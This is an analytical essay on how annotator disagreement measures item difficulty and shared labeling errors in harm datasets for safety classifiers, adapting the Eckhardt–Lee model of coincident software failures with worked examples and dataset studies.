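# Annotator disagreement as a measure of item difficulty and of coincident errors in harm labels

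## Harm labels, repeated annotation and the problem of shared mistakes

A harm label records a judgment about whether content is harmful, such as whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's reply is unsafe. Developers collect thousands of these labels to train the classifiers that screen social media posts and chatbot conversations, and to test how well those classifiers work. The people or language models that supply the labels are called annotators, and each text, conversation or image they label is called an item. Annotators often disagree about an item, and their disagreement can indicate how hard the item is to label correctly. Two groups of annotators working independently are also most likely to make the same mistake on hard items.

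In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate news comments on a four-step scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They defined a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the discussion. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains chatbot conversations that a large, deliberately diverse group of people rated for safety. For one of its broader questions, reprinted in *SimBench* (2025), annotators decide whether the bot's last reply seems unsafe for any reason, from violent content to bias to misinformation, and answer yes, no or unsure. In the sample conversation, a user says that everything is fine, and the bot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." The question gives annotators little help in deciding whether that reply is considerate or cold, or whether coldness counts as unsafe.

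### From several judgments to one label

Many annotators are crowdworkers who do small paid tasks through marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Other developers hire a data company. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) used a commercial team with a stable core of 20 to 30 long-term annotators, who had training and a qualifying exam before they started and were audited daily. Language models now do some of the labeling too. In *DT-Guard* (2026), a model relabeled publicly available safety data. Where the new label differed from the original, the model GLM-5.1 judged the item three more times and experts checked the result. *GLiGuard* (2026) kept the safe/unsafe labels that human annotators had given in an earlier project and used GPT-4.1 to add the type of harm. Reusing labels saves money, but any mistake in them is passed on to every classifier trained on them.

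Most datasets end up with one label per item, even when several people annotated it. Here, a labeling team means the annotators whose work produces that final label, together with their rule for settling disputes. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) reviewed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 48 used a simple majority vote. In 27, extra annotators from outside the original pool helped decide the label, and in eight the annotators met to discuss disputes. The creators of nine datasets discarded disputed items, which removes many of the hard cases from the data even though such cases still occur in practice.

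In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two of five human annotators label each item without seeing each other's decisions, and a language model judges it separately. A disputed item goes to a sixth person and a second language model, and each proposes an answer. The three annotators who have not yet labeled the item then vote between the proposals without knowing the source of either. *TWGuard* (2026) uses a simpler procedure in which at least two people label each item and discuss their differences until they agree. In both cases the published label is a single word, so a reader who sees only the label cannot tell whether the decision was unanimous or narrow.

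### One comment, five ratings

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. One Twitter comment tells its target that somebody else at least "served", "unlike you, a weirdo making memes online all day like a little lunatic". Two people rated it very toxic, one moderately toxic, one slightly toxic, and one not toxic at all. If "moderately toxic" or worse counts as toxic, a cut-off the researchers used for part of their analysis, the comment is toxic by three votes to two. If only "very toxic" counts, it is acceptable by three votes to two. Five other raters might have reversed the first result under the same cut-off.

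*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) sorts the reasons for disagreement into those that lie with the annotators, the comment, the instructions and chance, and all four could apply here. People have different tolerances for name-calling. The annotators saw the comment without the conversation around it, so they could not know whether it was a reply to something worse. "Served" presumably means military service, which some readers will care about more than others. The instructions may not specify how much a passing insult between strangers should count. An annotator may also have clicked the wrong button.

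Some evidence suggests that annotators disagree more because of differing standards than because of careless reading. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, three annotators label each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlight the words that decided their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared the highlights on posts that annotators split between "hateful" and "offensive". In 58.2% of the pairs who chose different labels, the words that both annotators marked made up at least half of all the words that either marked. Some pairs marked exactly the same words. These annotators apparently read the post the same way but applied different standards, although Muhumuza and colleagues concede that three judgments per post are too few to rule out slips. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators reviewed their own disagreements about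 toxic comments. In many cases the differing answers could be correct at the same time, and most of the other disagreements came from different readings that the annotators accepted as valid.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labeling as a kind of measurement and separate the difficulty of the item from an annotator's lasting tendencies and from passing lapses, such as those caused by fatigue. This distinction matters when deciding whether to hire more annotators, because one person's lapse gives no reason to expect the next person to lapse, whereas an ambiguous comment is ambiguous for everybody.

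With only one annotator per item, none of this would be visible. Repeated labeling, which collects several separate judgments of the same item, shows what share of people call it harmful and so gives a first, rough measure of difficulty. Its drawback is cost. Before settling on five ratings per comment, Kumar and colleagues had ten people rate each of 200 comments and measured how quickly the running result approached the ten-person average. The result was within 10% of that average for 37% of the comments after two ratings and for 78% after five. DICES covers far fewer items than Kumar and colleagues' full dataset but has many more ratings of each, with 990 conversations and, by the count in *SimBench*, about 72 responses per question.

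### Why pay for a second team

Repeated labeling within one team shows which items its members are unsure about. It does little to catch a mistake that most of them share, because the majority vote is then wrong and nobody notices. A developer might therefore pay a second team to label the same items without seeing the first team's answers, and send every item the two teams label differently to an adjudicator.

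Goyal and colleagues carried out the labeling half of this plan on a large scale. They recruited three groups with no members in common: African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators, and a control group who identified as neither. Each group gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments. On about 12% of the comments, the average rating from the African American or LGBTQ group differed from the control group's by at least one step on the scale. One such comment reads "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control annotators called it toxic and none of the five LGBTQ annotators did, so a developer with only the control group would have labeled it toxic with fair confidence. The direction of such differences is hard to predict. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated content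 about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabeled *BeaverTails*, a public collection of safety-labeled questions and answers. The paper extrapolates this range from pairs of language models, which disagreed on 10–20% of the items.

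Comparing two teams' labels can uncover errors only on items where the teams disagree. Suppose two teams each give yes-or-no labels to the same 100,000 items, and each mislabels 5% of them, or 5,000. When both teams are wrong about an item, they have given it the same label, so the comparison misses the error. If the errors are independent, meaning that one team's mistake doesn't change the chance of the other's, both teams err on 5% of 5% of the items, which is 0.25%, or 250. Each team also makes 4,750 errors that the other doesn't, so they disagree on 9,500 items. A flawless adjudicator who reviews only those items reduces the error rate from 5% to 0.25%.

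If both teams mislabel the same 5,000 items, they never disagree, so the adjudicator reviews nothing and the developer has paid twice for a dataset that is still 5% wrong. Each additional shared error leaves the adjudicator two fewer items to review. With 1,000 shared errors, the teams disagree on 8,000 items, and 1% of the labels remain wrong after adjudication. The value of the second team therefore depends as much on how many errors it shares with the first as on its error rate.

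Putting two annotation teams in separate offices and forbidding them to talk keeps one from copying the other, but both can still make the same mistake when a comment is hard to judge or their shared instructions are vague. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported the same problem in software. They ran a million tests on 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification, and counted far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini judged the assumption of independence untenable in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001). One explanation, from a model Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985, is that some inputs are harder than others for whoever writes the program.

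For harm labels, this leaves open how much difficulty varies from item to item in real data and, given that variation, how many errors a developer should expect two separate teams to share.

### Item mix, reference labels and agreement

Any answer depends on the item mix, meaning how often each kind of item turns up. This is the counterpart of what Littlewood and colleagues call a program's demand profile. A different mix can change the result a great deal even when the annotators stay the same. In a pilot study, Kumar and colleagues sorted comments by their score on Perspective, which automatically rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Agreement between annotators was 90% for comments scoring below 0.1 and 65.2% for those between 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers then drew most of their dataset from the contested middle and upper bands. Weighted by that mix, the pilot figures average about 72% agreement.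 On a site where nine comments in ten fall into the lowest band and the rest are spread evenly over the others, the same figures average about 88%.

*Paved with True Intents* (2026) is a more extreme case. Its prompts include many borderline ones, drawn from the mistakes of a strong safety classifier, and 27.5% of those that annotators labeled again switched between harmful and safe. Because the prompts were selected to be hard, this rate would be a poor guide to ordinary traffic. The 5% in the example above is also an average over a particular mix of items, so a team that achieves it on everyday posts may do much worse on a batch of users' appeals.

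Counting errors also requires a reference label, the label that counts as correct, whether it comes from experts, a large panel or a written policy. For the comment about fear for gay relatives, the choice of reference label determines which of the two groups was wrong. Zhang and colleagues doubt that toxicity always has a correct label. Chew and colleagues allow for either one truth that all annotators share or a separate truth for each annotator. On the second view, two people can disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous." is offensive without either having made a mistake. Disagreement is therefore evidence about errors, but it cannot simply be counted as error.

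Dataset makers usually report only an agreement figure, and often not even that, as Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, an audit of 2,667 annotation tasks. Raw agreement can be high by chance when one label dominates. If two teams each label 95% of items safe at random, they can be expected to agree on 90.5% of all items. Chance-corrected agreement accounts for this by dividing the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible beyond chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random labeling. If the same two teams agreed on 92% of the items, they would score only about 0.16. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are the common versions. In the audit, the human annotators agreed on 79.2% of their answers, with an average alpha of 0.585.

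*Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) gives the natural measure for two teams, a form of kappa in which every comparison pairs an annotator from one labeling with an annotator from the other. A high score does not rule out shared mistakes. In the earlier example of two teams with 5% errors, if half the items are harmful and errors in both directions are equally common, kappa between the teams' final labels is 0.81 when their errors are independent and 1 when they make all their errors together.

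## The Eckhardt–Lee model applied to labeling

In the early 1980s, engineers who needed very reliable software for tasks such as flight control were considering having several teams write the same program separately. The versions would run side by side so that the others could outvote one that failed. How well this worked would depend on how often the versions failed on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how to calculate that frequency. The mathematics is not specific to code, so it also applies to annotators once the terms are renamed.

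### Two random draws

In the model, both the input and the program are random. A program in use meets a series of situations, which Littlewood and colleagues call demands, and each demand occurs with some fixed probability. For a nuclear reactor's safety system, a demand might be a particular sequence of temperatures and pressures. Nobody knows in advance exactly what a team will write, so Eckhardt and Lee treat the finished program as a random draw from all the programs that people might write to the same specification.

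A given program either fails on a demand x or it doesn't. The difficulty of x, written θ(x), is the proportion of the population of possible programs that would fail on x. If three programmers in ten would write a program that fails on x, θ(x) is 0.3. The average of θ over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs, is μ, the probability that a random program fails on a random demand.

Now suppose that two teams work separately, so that their programs are two independent draws from the population. On a fixed demand x, each program fails with probability θ(x). Knowing that one has failed on x tells us nothing more about the other, so the probabilities multiply:

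P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

This is conditional independence. Littlewood and colleagues call it a strong assumption, perhaps an unattainable ideal, because it requires the teams to have been kept perfectly separate.

In use, though, the demand varies. The overall probability of a joint failure is therefore the average of θ(x)² over the demands, written E[θ²]. When a quantity varies, the average of its square is larger than the square of its average, and the difference between the two is its variance:

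P(both fail) = E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ)

The first term, μ², is the product of the two failure rates, as in the earlier example of two teams with independent errors. The second term, Var(θ), is the amount added by uneven difficulty. A variance can't be negative, so under this model two separate programs fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. The difference arises because the same condition applies to both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

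The same reasoning explains why one failure makes another more likely. If we see a program fail and don't know how hard the demand was, the failure is evidence that it was a hard one. That raises our estimate of the chance that the next program will fail on it too:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ²] / μ = μ + Var(θ) / μ

If the variance is zero, the right-hand side is just μ, and the first program's failure doesn't change the probability that the second will fail. Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately written programs fail independently only in this case, when θ is the same for every demand that ever occurs. They thought this unlikely in most applications. An engineer who multiplies two failure rates to get the probability that both programs fail is still assuming a constant θ, perhaps without realizing it.

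Programs that rarely fail can still fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they made up a distribution that seemed reasonable. In it, almost 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and even on the hardest inputs, which make up one in 100,000, only a tenth of programs fail. A random program fails about twice in 10,000 runs, but two programs fail together about six times in a million, roughly 145 times as often as independence predicts. A majority-voting system would need seventeen versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

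### An example with five demands

Littlewood and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A team produces one of four possible programs, here called A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. One of the five possible demands accounts for 99% of use.

| Demand | Share of use | Programs that fail | Difficulty θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 99% | none | 0 |
| x2 | 0.1% | A | 0.1 |
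| x3 | 0.4% | B, C | 0.6 |
| x4 | 0.45% | A, B, C | 0.7 |
| x5 | 0.05% | D | 0.3 |

The difficulty of x3, for instance, is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, the probability that a team writes either B or C. Weighting each difficulty by its share of use gives μ = 0.0058. Weighting the squared difficulties the same way gives a joint failure probability of 0.0037. If failures were independent, it would be 0.0058², or 0.0000336, which is about 110 times lower. Once one program has failed, a second fails on the same demand 64% of the time. The second program still helps, since 0.0037 is less than 0.0058, but far less than it would if failures were independent.

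The figure of 0.0037 is an average over all the pairs two teams might produce. A and D never fail together, but B and C fail on exactly the same demands, so a buyer who gets those two gains nothing from the second. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, count the model's reliance on an average among its limitations, because someone responsible for a real system also wants to know the risk of getting an unusually bad pair. Because the figure is an average, one lucky pair is no evidence against the model. Eckhardt and Lee compare it to a coin that comes up heads twice in two tosses, which doesn't show that the coin is biased.

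### From programs to annotators

When the model is applied to labeling, an annotator or a whole labeling team takes the place of the program. An item corresponds to a demand, the item mix to the demand profile, and the labeling guidelines to the specification. A failure is a label that differs from the reference label. θ(x) is then the probability that a randomly drawn annotator or team labels item x wrongly, and E[θ²] is the share of items that two of them both mislabel.

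Unlike the programs in the model, an annotator may answer the same question differently on different days. The derivation still holds if θ(x) includes the chance of a slip as well as the chance of drawing an annotator who misjudges the item, and if one annotator's slips are independent of another's.

Contact between annotators is a more serious problem. If they can see each other's answers, or if the screen shows all of them the same suggested label, one person's mistake on an item makes the next person's more likely. The rate of coincident errors can then exceed even E[θ²]. Vague guidelines don't have this effect if everyone in the population works from the same ones, because θ already includes the difficulty they add to certain items.

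Littlewood and colleagues point out that a demand's difficulty can change with the process used to develop the programs. Similarly, a comment is difficult only relative to the people who might label it and the instructions they follow. Two teams with different recruits or methods may find different items hard, a possibility that Littlewood and Miller (1989) added to the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*.

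A hypothetical batch of 1,000 items shows how much uneven difficulty can matter. Suppose 900 items are easy, like plain greetings and outright threats, and a team mislabels each with probability 0.02. Another 80 are doubtful, with a difficulty of 0.30, and the last 20 are misleading, with a difficulty of 0.80. The misleading items might be affectionate messages that most annotators wrongly label harmful because they contain a slur that members of a group use among themselves.

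| Items | Difficulty θ | Expected errors by one team | Expected errors shared by both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy | 0.02 | 18 | 0.36 |
| 80 doubtful | 0.30 | 24 | 7.2 |
| 20 misleading | 0.80 | 16 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 in all | 0.058 on average | 58 | 20.36 |

Each team mislabels 5.8% of the items on average, and both teams mislabel 2.04%. If their errors were independent, both would mislabel 0.34%, one sixth as many. The difference of 1.70 percentage points is Var(θ). The 20 misleading items make up 2% of the batch but account for 63% of the shared errors.

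The second team mislabels 5.8% of all items but 35% of the items that the first team mislabels. The second rate is higher because the first team's errors are concentrated on hard items. Easy items make up 90% of the batch but account for only 18 of the first team's 58 expected errors, or 31%. The other 69% fall on doubtful or misleading items, which the second team is also likely to mislabel.

A developer who sends every disagreement to a flawless adjudicator would reduce the error rate from 5.8% to 2.04%. That may well be worth paying for, but a developer who had assumed that annotators' errors were independent would expect 0.34%. The adjudicator would also review about 75 disagreements instead of the 109 expected under independence.

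None of this can be inferred from the error rate alone. At 5.8%, the teams would share about three errors if every item were equally hard, and all 58 if every team were certain to mislabel 58 particular items and no others.

### Measurements from software

The 27 student-written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson checked the results against those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the student programs never failed in one million tests, and the worst failed on just under 1% of them. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 127 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

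Knight and Leveson's counts also give rough estimates of the probabilities in the model. A program drawn at random from the 27 failed on about 0.07% of the tests, and a random pair failed together on about 0.0013%. The joint rate is about 26 times what it would be if the programs failed independently (the square of the single failure rate). When one program failed a test, another had about a 1.8% chance of failing it too.

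Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer checked whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the task had been hardest. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggested that testing may catch one-off mistakes more easily and leave the shared ones behind.

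Twenty-seven programs are too few to show the difficulty of each input in any detail. According to van der Meulen's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), nobody had published a difficulty function before the project it describes, because nobody had enough programs written to the same specification. The project got its programs from the Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid where anyone can submit solutions to programming problems.

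For one of these problems, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, had 36,123 submissions from 13,575 programmers. They ran the programs on 2,500 inputs and defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of programmers' first submissions that failed on it. Each input was a pair of numbers, and the program had to examine every number between them. About a third of the first submissions they classified failed when the first number was larger than the second, because the programmers hadn't allowed for that order. This made the difficulty function clearly uneven, with higher values on the half of the inputs where the larger number came first.

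Van der Meulen and Revilla then removed the least reliable programs step by step and recalculated how much a second program would help. While the pool still contained many bad programs, the two programs in a pair failed together about as often as they would if their failures were independent. Once the average failure rate fell below 0.5%, a single program failed about 100 times as often as a pair, and removing more bad programs did little to change that ratio. If failures were independent, the ratio would be 2,000 at a failure rate of 0.05%.

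Sixty more problems gave similar results on average, though with wide variation. In one, the task was to find the last non-zero digit of a factorial, and the most reliable of the faulty programs all failed on the same input, 9375, so pairing two of them would not have improved reliability. If labeling works the same way, better training could make each team more accurate without making a second team proportionally more useful, because the remaining mistakes would tend to be ones that people share.

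Difficulty can also be almost constant across inputs. Van der Meulen's thesis includes a study, conducted with Bentley and Bishop, of 2,529 programs that used an object's velocity and the time to calculate how far it had moved. The average failure rate was 18.6%, hundreds of times that of Knight and Leveson's programs. Yet pairs failed together on 3.61% of inputs, barely more than the 3.47% expected under independence. More than half of the faulty programs failed on all or nearly all inputs, so they hardly made one input harder than another.

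The small excess in that study came mostly from there being two versions of the specification. One version specified displacement, which is negative when the object moves backward, and the other specified distance, which is never negative. The researchers treated displacement as correct, so 189 programs that calculated distance failed whenever the velocity was negative. Without those programs, the rate of joint failure was 2.60%, which matches the rate expected under independence to two decimal places.

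An annotator who clicks at random is like a program that fails on everything. Such annotators raise the error rate by about the same amount on every item, which adds to μ but little or nothing to Var(θ). If two of them work separately, their errors coincide only by chance. Conflicting guidelines are more like the two versions of the specification, because they cause errors on one particular kind of item.

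Variation between items therefore has a different effect from variation between annotators. Littlewood and Miller show that the mathematics still holds when inputs and programs are swapped. If annotators differ in how careful they are, someone who has mislabeled one item is more likely to mislabel the next. But two separately drawn annotators will err on the same item more often than chance only if some items are harder than others.

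### Repeated labels as repeated programs

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone developing a new system could estimate θ(x), even for a single demand, because doing so would take many independently written programs. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment logged an average of nearly 48 hours each on their programs. Few developers would pay for dozens of programs to find out whether two were enough. Van der Meulen found the model useful for philosophical discussion but wrote that nobody had really applied it.

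Labels are much cheaper than programs. Each additional person who labels an item is another draw from the population of annotators, equivalent to another program run on the same demand. Suppose 72 people rate a chatbot conversation, about as many as in DICES, and 18 of them contradict the reference label. The conversation's difficulty is then about 0.25. Repeating the count for every item shows how difficulty varies over the item mix, which is the information software engineers lacked.

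Estimating a comment's difficulty this way requires a reference label, and few harm datasets have one as dependable as the heavily tested program Knight and Leveson used. With five ratings per comment, as in Kumar and colleagues' dataset, each comment's estimate can only be a multiple of 0.2. The spread of such coarse estimates exaggerates the real variation in difficulty unless the researcher corrects for it.

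The people who supply the repeated labels must also resemble those who will do the actual labeling. The groups in Goyal and colleagues' study rated some comments quite differently, so difficulty estimates from one group could be badly wrong for another.

Even with a good reference label and plenty of suitable annotators, repeated labels measure how difficult an item is for individuals, whereas a developer who hires a second team is paying for the team's final labels. Difficulty for a team can differ from difficulty for its members because a majority vote corrects scattered errors but not widely shared ones. Also, if a supervisor teaches a whole team the same misreading of a rule, the team's repeated labels will make the affected items look hard, even though another team might label them correctly. Measuring difficulty for teams directly would require many teams to label the same items, and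 Goyal and colleagues had only three groups.

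## From disagreement to error: the choice of reference label

Repeated labels show how often annotators disagree with each other, but the Eckhardt–Lee model requires the rate at which they are wrong, which can be very different.

Suppose one annotator in ten would mislabel a comment, so that its difficulty θ is 0.1. Two randomly drawn annotators disagree about it if one is right and the other wrong. That can happen in either order, so the probability is 2θ(1−θ), or 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The probability is also 18% if nine in ten would mislabel it. In both cases the votes split nine to one, and the votes alone don't show which side is right. But the probability that both annotators are wrong is 1% in the first case and 81% in the second.

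Disagreement is greatest, at 50%, when θ is one half. As θ rises further, disagreement falls, reaching zero when every annotator is wrong. If a comment contains an insult so new that no annotator recognizes it, they will all label the comment harmless, and it will look like one of the easiest items in the batch.

### Counting shared errors

Let D be the disagreement rate, the probability that two randomly drawn annotators give a randomly drawn item different labels. Assume for now that there are only two labels, harmful and acceptable, so two annotators who are both wrong must agree.

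Two annotators with a mean error rate of μ make 2μ errors per item between them. An error that both make counts twice in that total. An error that only one of them makes counts once, and it also produces a disagreement. So:

2μ = 2 × P(both wrong) + D

P(both wrong) = μ − D/2

This is just arithmetic and doesn't assume independence. It holds for any two annotators or teams, even if one copied from the other, as long as μ is the average of their error rates.

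A second formula comes from Eckhardt and Lee's result that, for separate random draws, P(both wrong) is at least μ². Putting μ − D/2 in its place and rearranging gives:

μ(1 − μ) ≥ D/2

The gap between the two sides is exactly Var(θ).

The hypothetical batch of 1,000 items from the previous section provides a check on the first formula.

| Items | Difficulty θ | Chance that two annotators disagree | Expected disagreements |
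|---|---|---|---|
| 900 easy | 0.02 | 3.92% | 35.3 |
| 80 doubtful | 0.30 | 42% | 33.6 |
| 20 misleading | 0.80 | 32% | 6.4 |
| 1,000 in all | 0.058 on average | 7.53% on average | 75.3 |

With μ at 5.8% and D at 7.53%, the formula gives a shared error rate of 5.8 − 3.76 = 2.04%, the same as before. The misleading items account for 63% of the shared errors but under 9% of the disagreements, so someone who looked for these items by reading the disputed ones would mostly read other items.

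Now suppose that only the disagreement rate is known. The second formula sets a minimum for μ. Provided that annotators are right more often than wrong,

μ ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2

which is 3.9% for this batch. At that minimum, both annotators would be wrong on only 0.15% of items. If μ were 10%, they would both be wrong on 6.2%. All of these figures fit the same 75 disagreements.

So estimating shared errors from disagreement data also requires the mean error rate, μ, against some reference. A developer can estimate this single number by checking a random sample of the labels instead of finding a reference label for every item. The estimate has to be good, because any mistake in μ carries over in full to the estimate of shared errors. Taking μ to be 6.8% when it is really 5.8% raises that estimate by half, from 2.0% to 3.0%.

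When a task offers a third answer, such as "unsure", two wrong annotators can disagree with each other, so μ − D/2 becomes a lower bound on the rate at which both are wrong.

### The majority as the reference

The easiest reference to obtain is the label that most of the annotator population would choose, because we can estimate it from the repeated labels. If the harm share p(x) is the probability that a random annotator calls item x harmful, then θ(x) is the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x). It can't exceed 0.5, because a label that more than half the population gives is correct by definition.

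This means that once one annotator has mislabeled an item, a second also mislabels it at most half the time. The rate of shared errors, μ − D/2, is therefore at most μ/2, so μ is at most D. For the 1,000-item batch, a disagreement rate of 7.5% would put the mean error rate between 3.9% and 7.5% without any outside information.

That convenience follows from the definition and is not evidence about the annotators. The 20 misleading items in the batch have a difficulty of 0.8, so using the majority label as the reference replaces their correct labels with wrong ones and lowers their difficulty to 0.2. Although the annotators' answers are unchanged, the mean error rate falls from 5.8% to 4.6%, the rate of shared errors falls from 2.04% to 0.84%, and a second annotator repeats 18% of the first one's errors instead of 35%.

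The majority also depends on whom the developer asks. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, describe DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images with the prompts that produced them. They recruited 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and obtained about 32 ratings of each image. To see how a small panel's makeup affects its verdicts, they repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the other panel passed, so the correct label for those images depends on which population the developer chooses.

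The wording of the question matters too. DIVE's raters scored each image from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found it themselves and for how harmful they thought others would find it. Men averaged 0.85 on the first question and 1.24 on the second, and women averaged 1.08 and 1.33. Most raters could easily judge the same image acceptable on one question and harmful on the other.

### Expert judgment

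If experts supply the reference label, most annotators can be wrong. In one part of the *DICES Dataset*, 123 crowd annotators each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. One of the in-house specialists who write the rating guidelines also gave each conversation a "gold" label, which a pool of five experts then verified. The gold label contradicted the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%.

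These figures give rough lower bounds on annotator error. If at least half of the crowd is wrong on 34% of items, the mean error rate is at least 17%, and two randomly drawn annotators are both wrong on at least 8.5% of items. The true values must be higher, since some annotators also err on the other 66%. Hiring more people from the same crowd wouldn't help with the 34%, because it would only make the same majority answer more certain.

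The gold labels are less informative about whether experts agree among themselves, because checking a colleague's answer is different from labeling an item from scratch. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists separately rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session practicing with the scale together, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

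The psychiatrists' agreement was poor on all eight factors. Jafari and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. The values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by a common rule of thumb anything below 0.40 is poor. Low values don't necessarily mean that the psychiatrists were far apart on every reply, because the measure also falls when the replies are much alike, as competent models' replies may be.

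The experts disagreed widely on one factor, whether a reply made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Expert A gave every reply a 3, 4 or 5. If 3 were the pass mark, A would pass every reply and C would fail at least 92% of them. Whichever expert supplied the reference labels, the other would be counted wrong on every reply that C failed.

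Interviews afterward showed that the experts had all understood the scale but disagreed because they valued different things in a reply. Expert C gave high marks only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI, not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, whereas Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again.

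The psychiatrists differed most over replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Individual scores for these replies were about 0.60 points from the average, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD could plausibly be as small as 0.02 points, so it is weaker evidence than the overall lack of agreement.

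Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would produce a better reference, because it might only make the experts conform and it assumes there is a right answer to find. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." This is a fair objection to having the three argue until they agree, but a weaker one to writing down a rule. If the scale had required each reply to disclose that it came from an AI, A and C could both have applied that rule, whatever they thought of it, though someone would still have had to choose it.

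The study used only three experts, all trained in the United States, and each rated every reply once. It shows that a reference label can depend heavily on which expert gives it, but not how often this happens or how often the same psychiatrist would give a different score on another day.

### A written policy

A written policy makes the standard explicit, but people still have to apply it. The images in DIVE came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge whose participants submitted AI-generated images they considered unsafe. Five raters trained in safety policy then labeled each image "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure".

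Rastogi and colleagues published the number of "unsafe" votes for 5,219 of these images. On 78% of them, the policy raters either all voted "unsafe" or none did. If "unsure" counts as a vote against "unsafe", two randomly chosen policy raters would disagree on about 10% of the images. The second formula implies that the average policy rater departs from the policy on at least 5.5% of them. That minimum holds whatever the policy's correct answers are, unless the raters are wrong more often than right.

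The more worrying cases are the 1,768 images in the 78% that the submitter called unsafe and none of the five policy raters did. If the submitter was right about an image, all five raters made the same error, with no disagreement among them to reveal it. Participants had an obvious reason to call their own entries unsafe, so many of these may not be errors, and we can't tell from the raters' votes alone.

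Rastogi and colleagues deliberately favored images with divided votes for DIVE. The same calculation for their 1,000 images gives a disagreement rate of about 29%, and the policy raters' majority vote labeled only 24% of the images unsafe. With the larger, more diverse group's ratings as the reference, the policy raters missed a high proportion of the images that the group rated harmful for bias and a smaller proportion of the sexually explicit and violent ones.

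*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports the same pattern for bias, but it also describes some violent images that experts considered unsafe and diverse raters considered safe. In the DICES conversations, the experts were usually stricter. A developer therefore can't convert one kind of reference label into another by assuming that experts are always stricter or always more lenient than the public.

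The policy may allow an image that many people find offensive, so a "miss" in this comparison isn't necessarily a mistake under it. The diverse raters were asked about harm, while the policy raters had been trained to apply guidelines. Rastogi and colleagues had no information about the policy raters' age, gender or ethnicity, so they couldn't tell whether training or background explained the difference.

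An expert or policy reference puts no ceiling on difficulty, and it can expose mistakes that most annotators share. But its labels come from a few people, whose own errors distort the estimate of μ.

### Slips, unclear rules and differing values

A mean error rate combines several kinds of disagreement with the reference label. Some are slips that the same person wouldn't repeat. Others occur because annotators misread a rule or the rule doesn't cover the case, and others because annotators considered the item and reached a different view.

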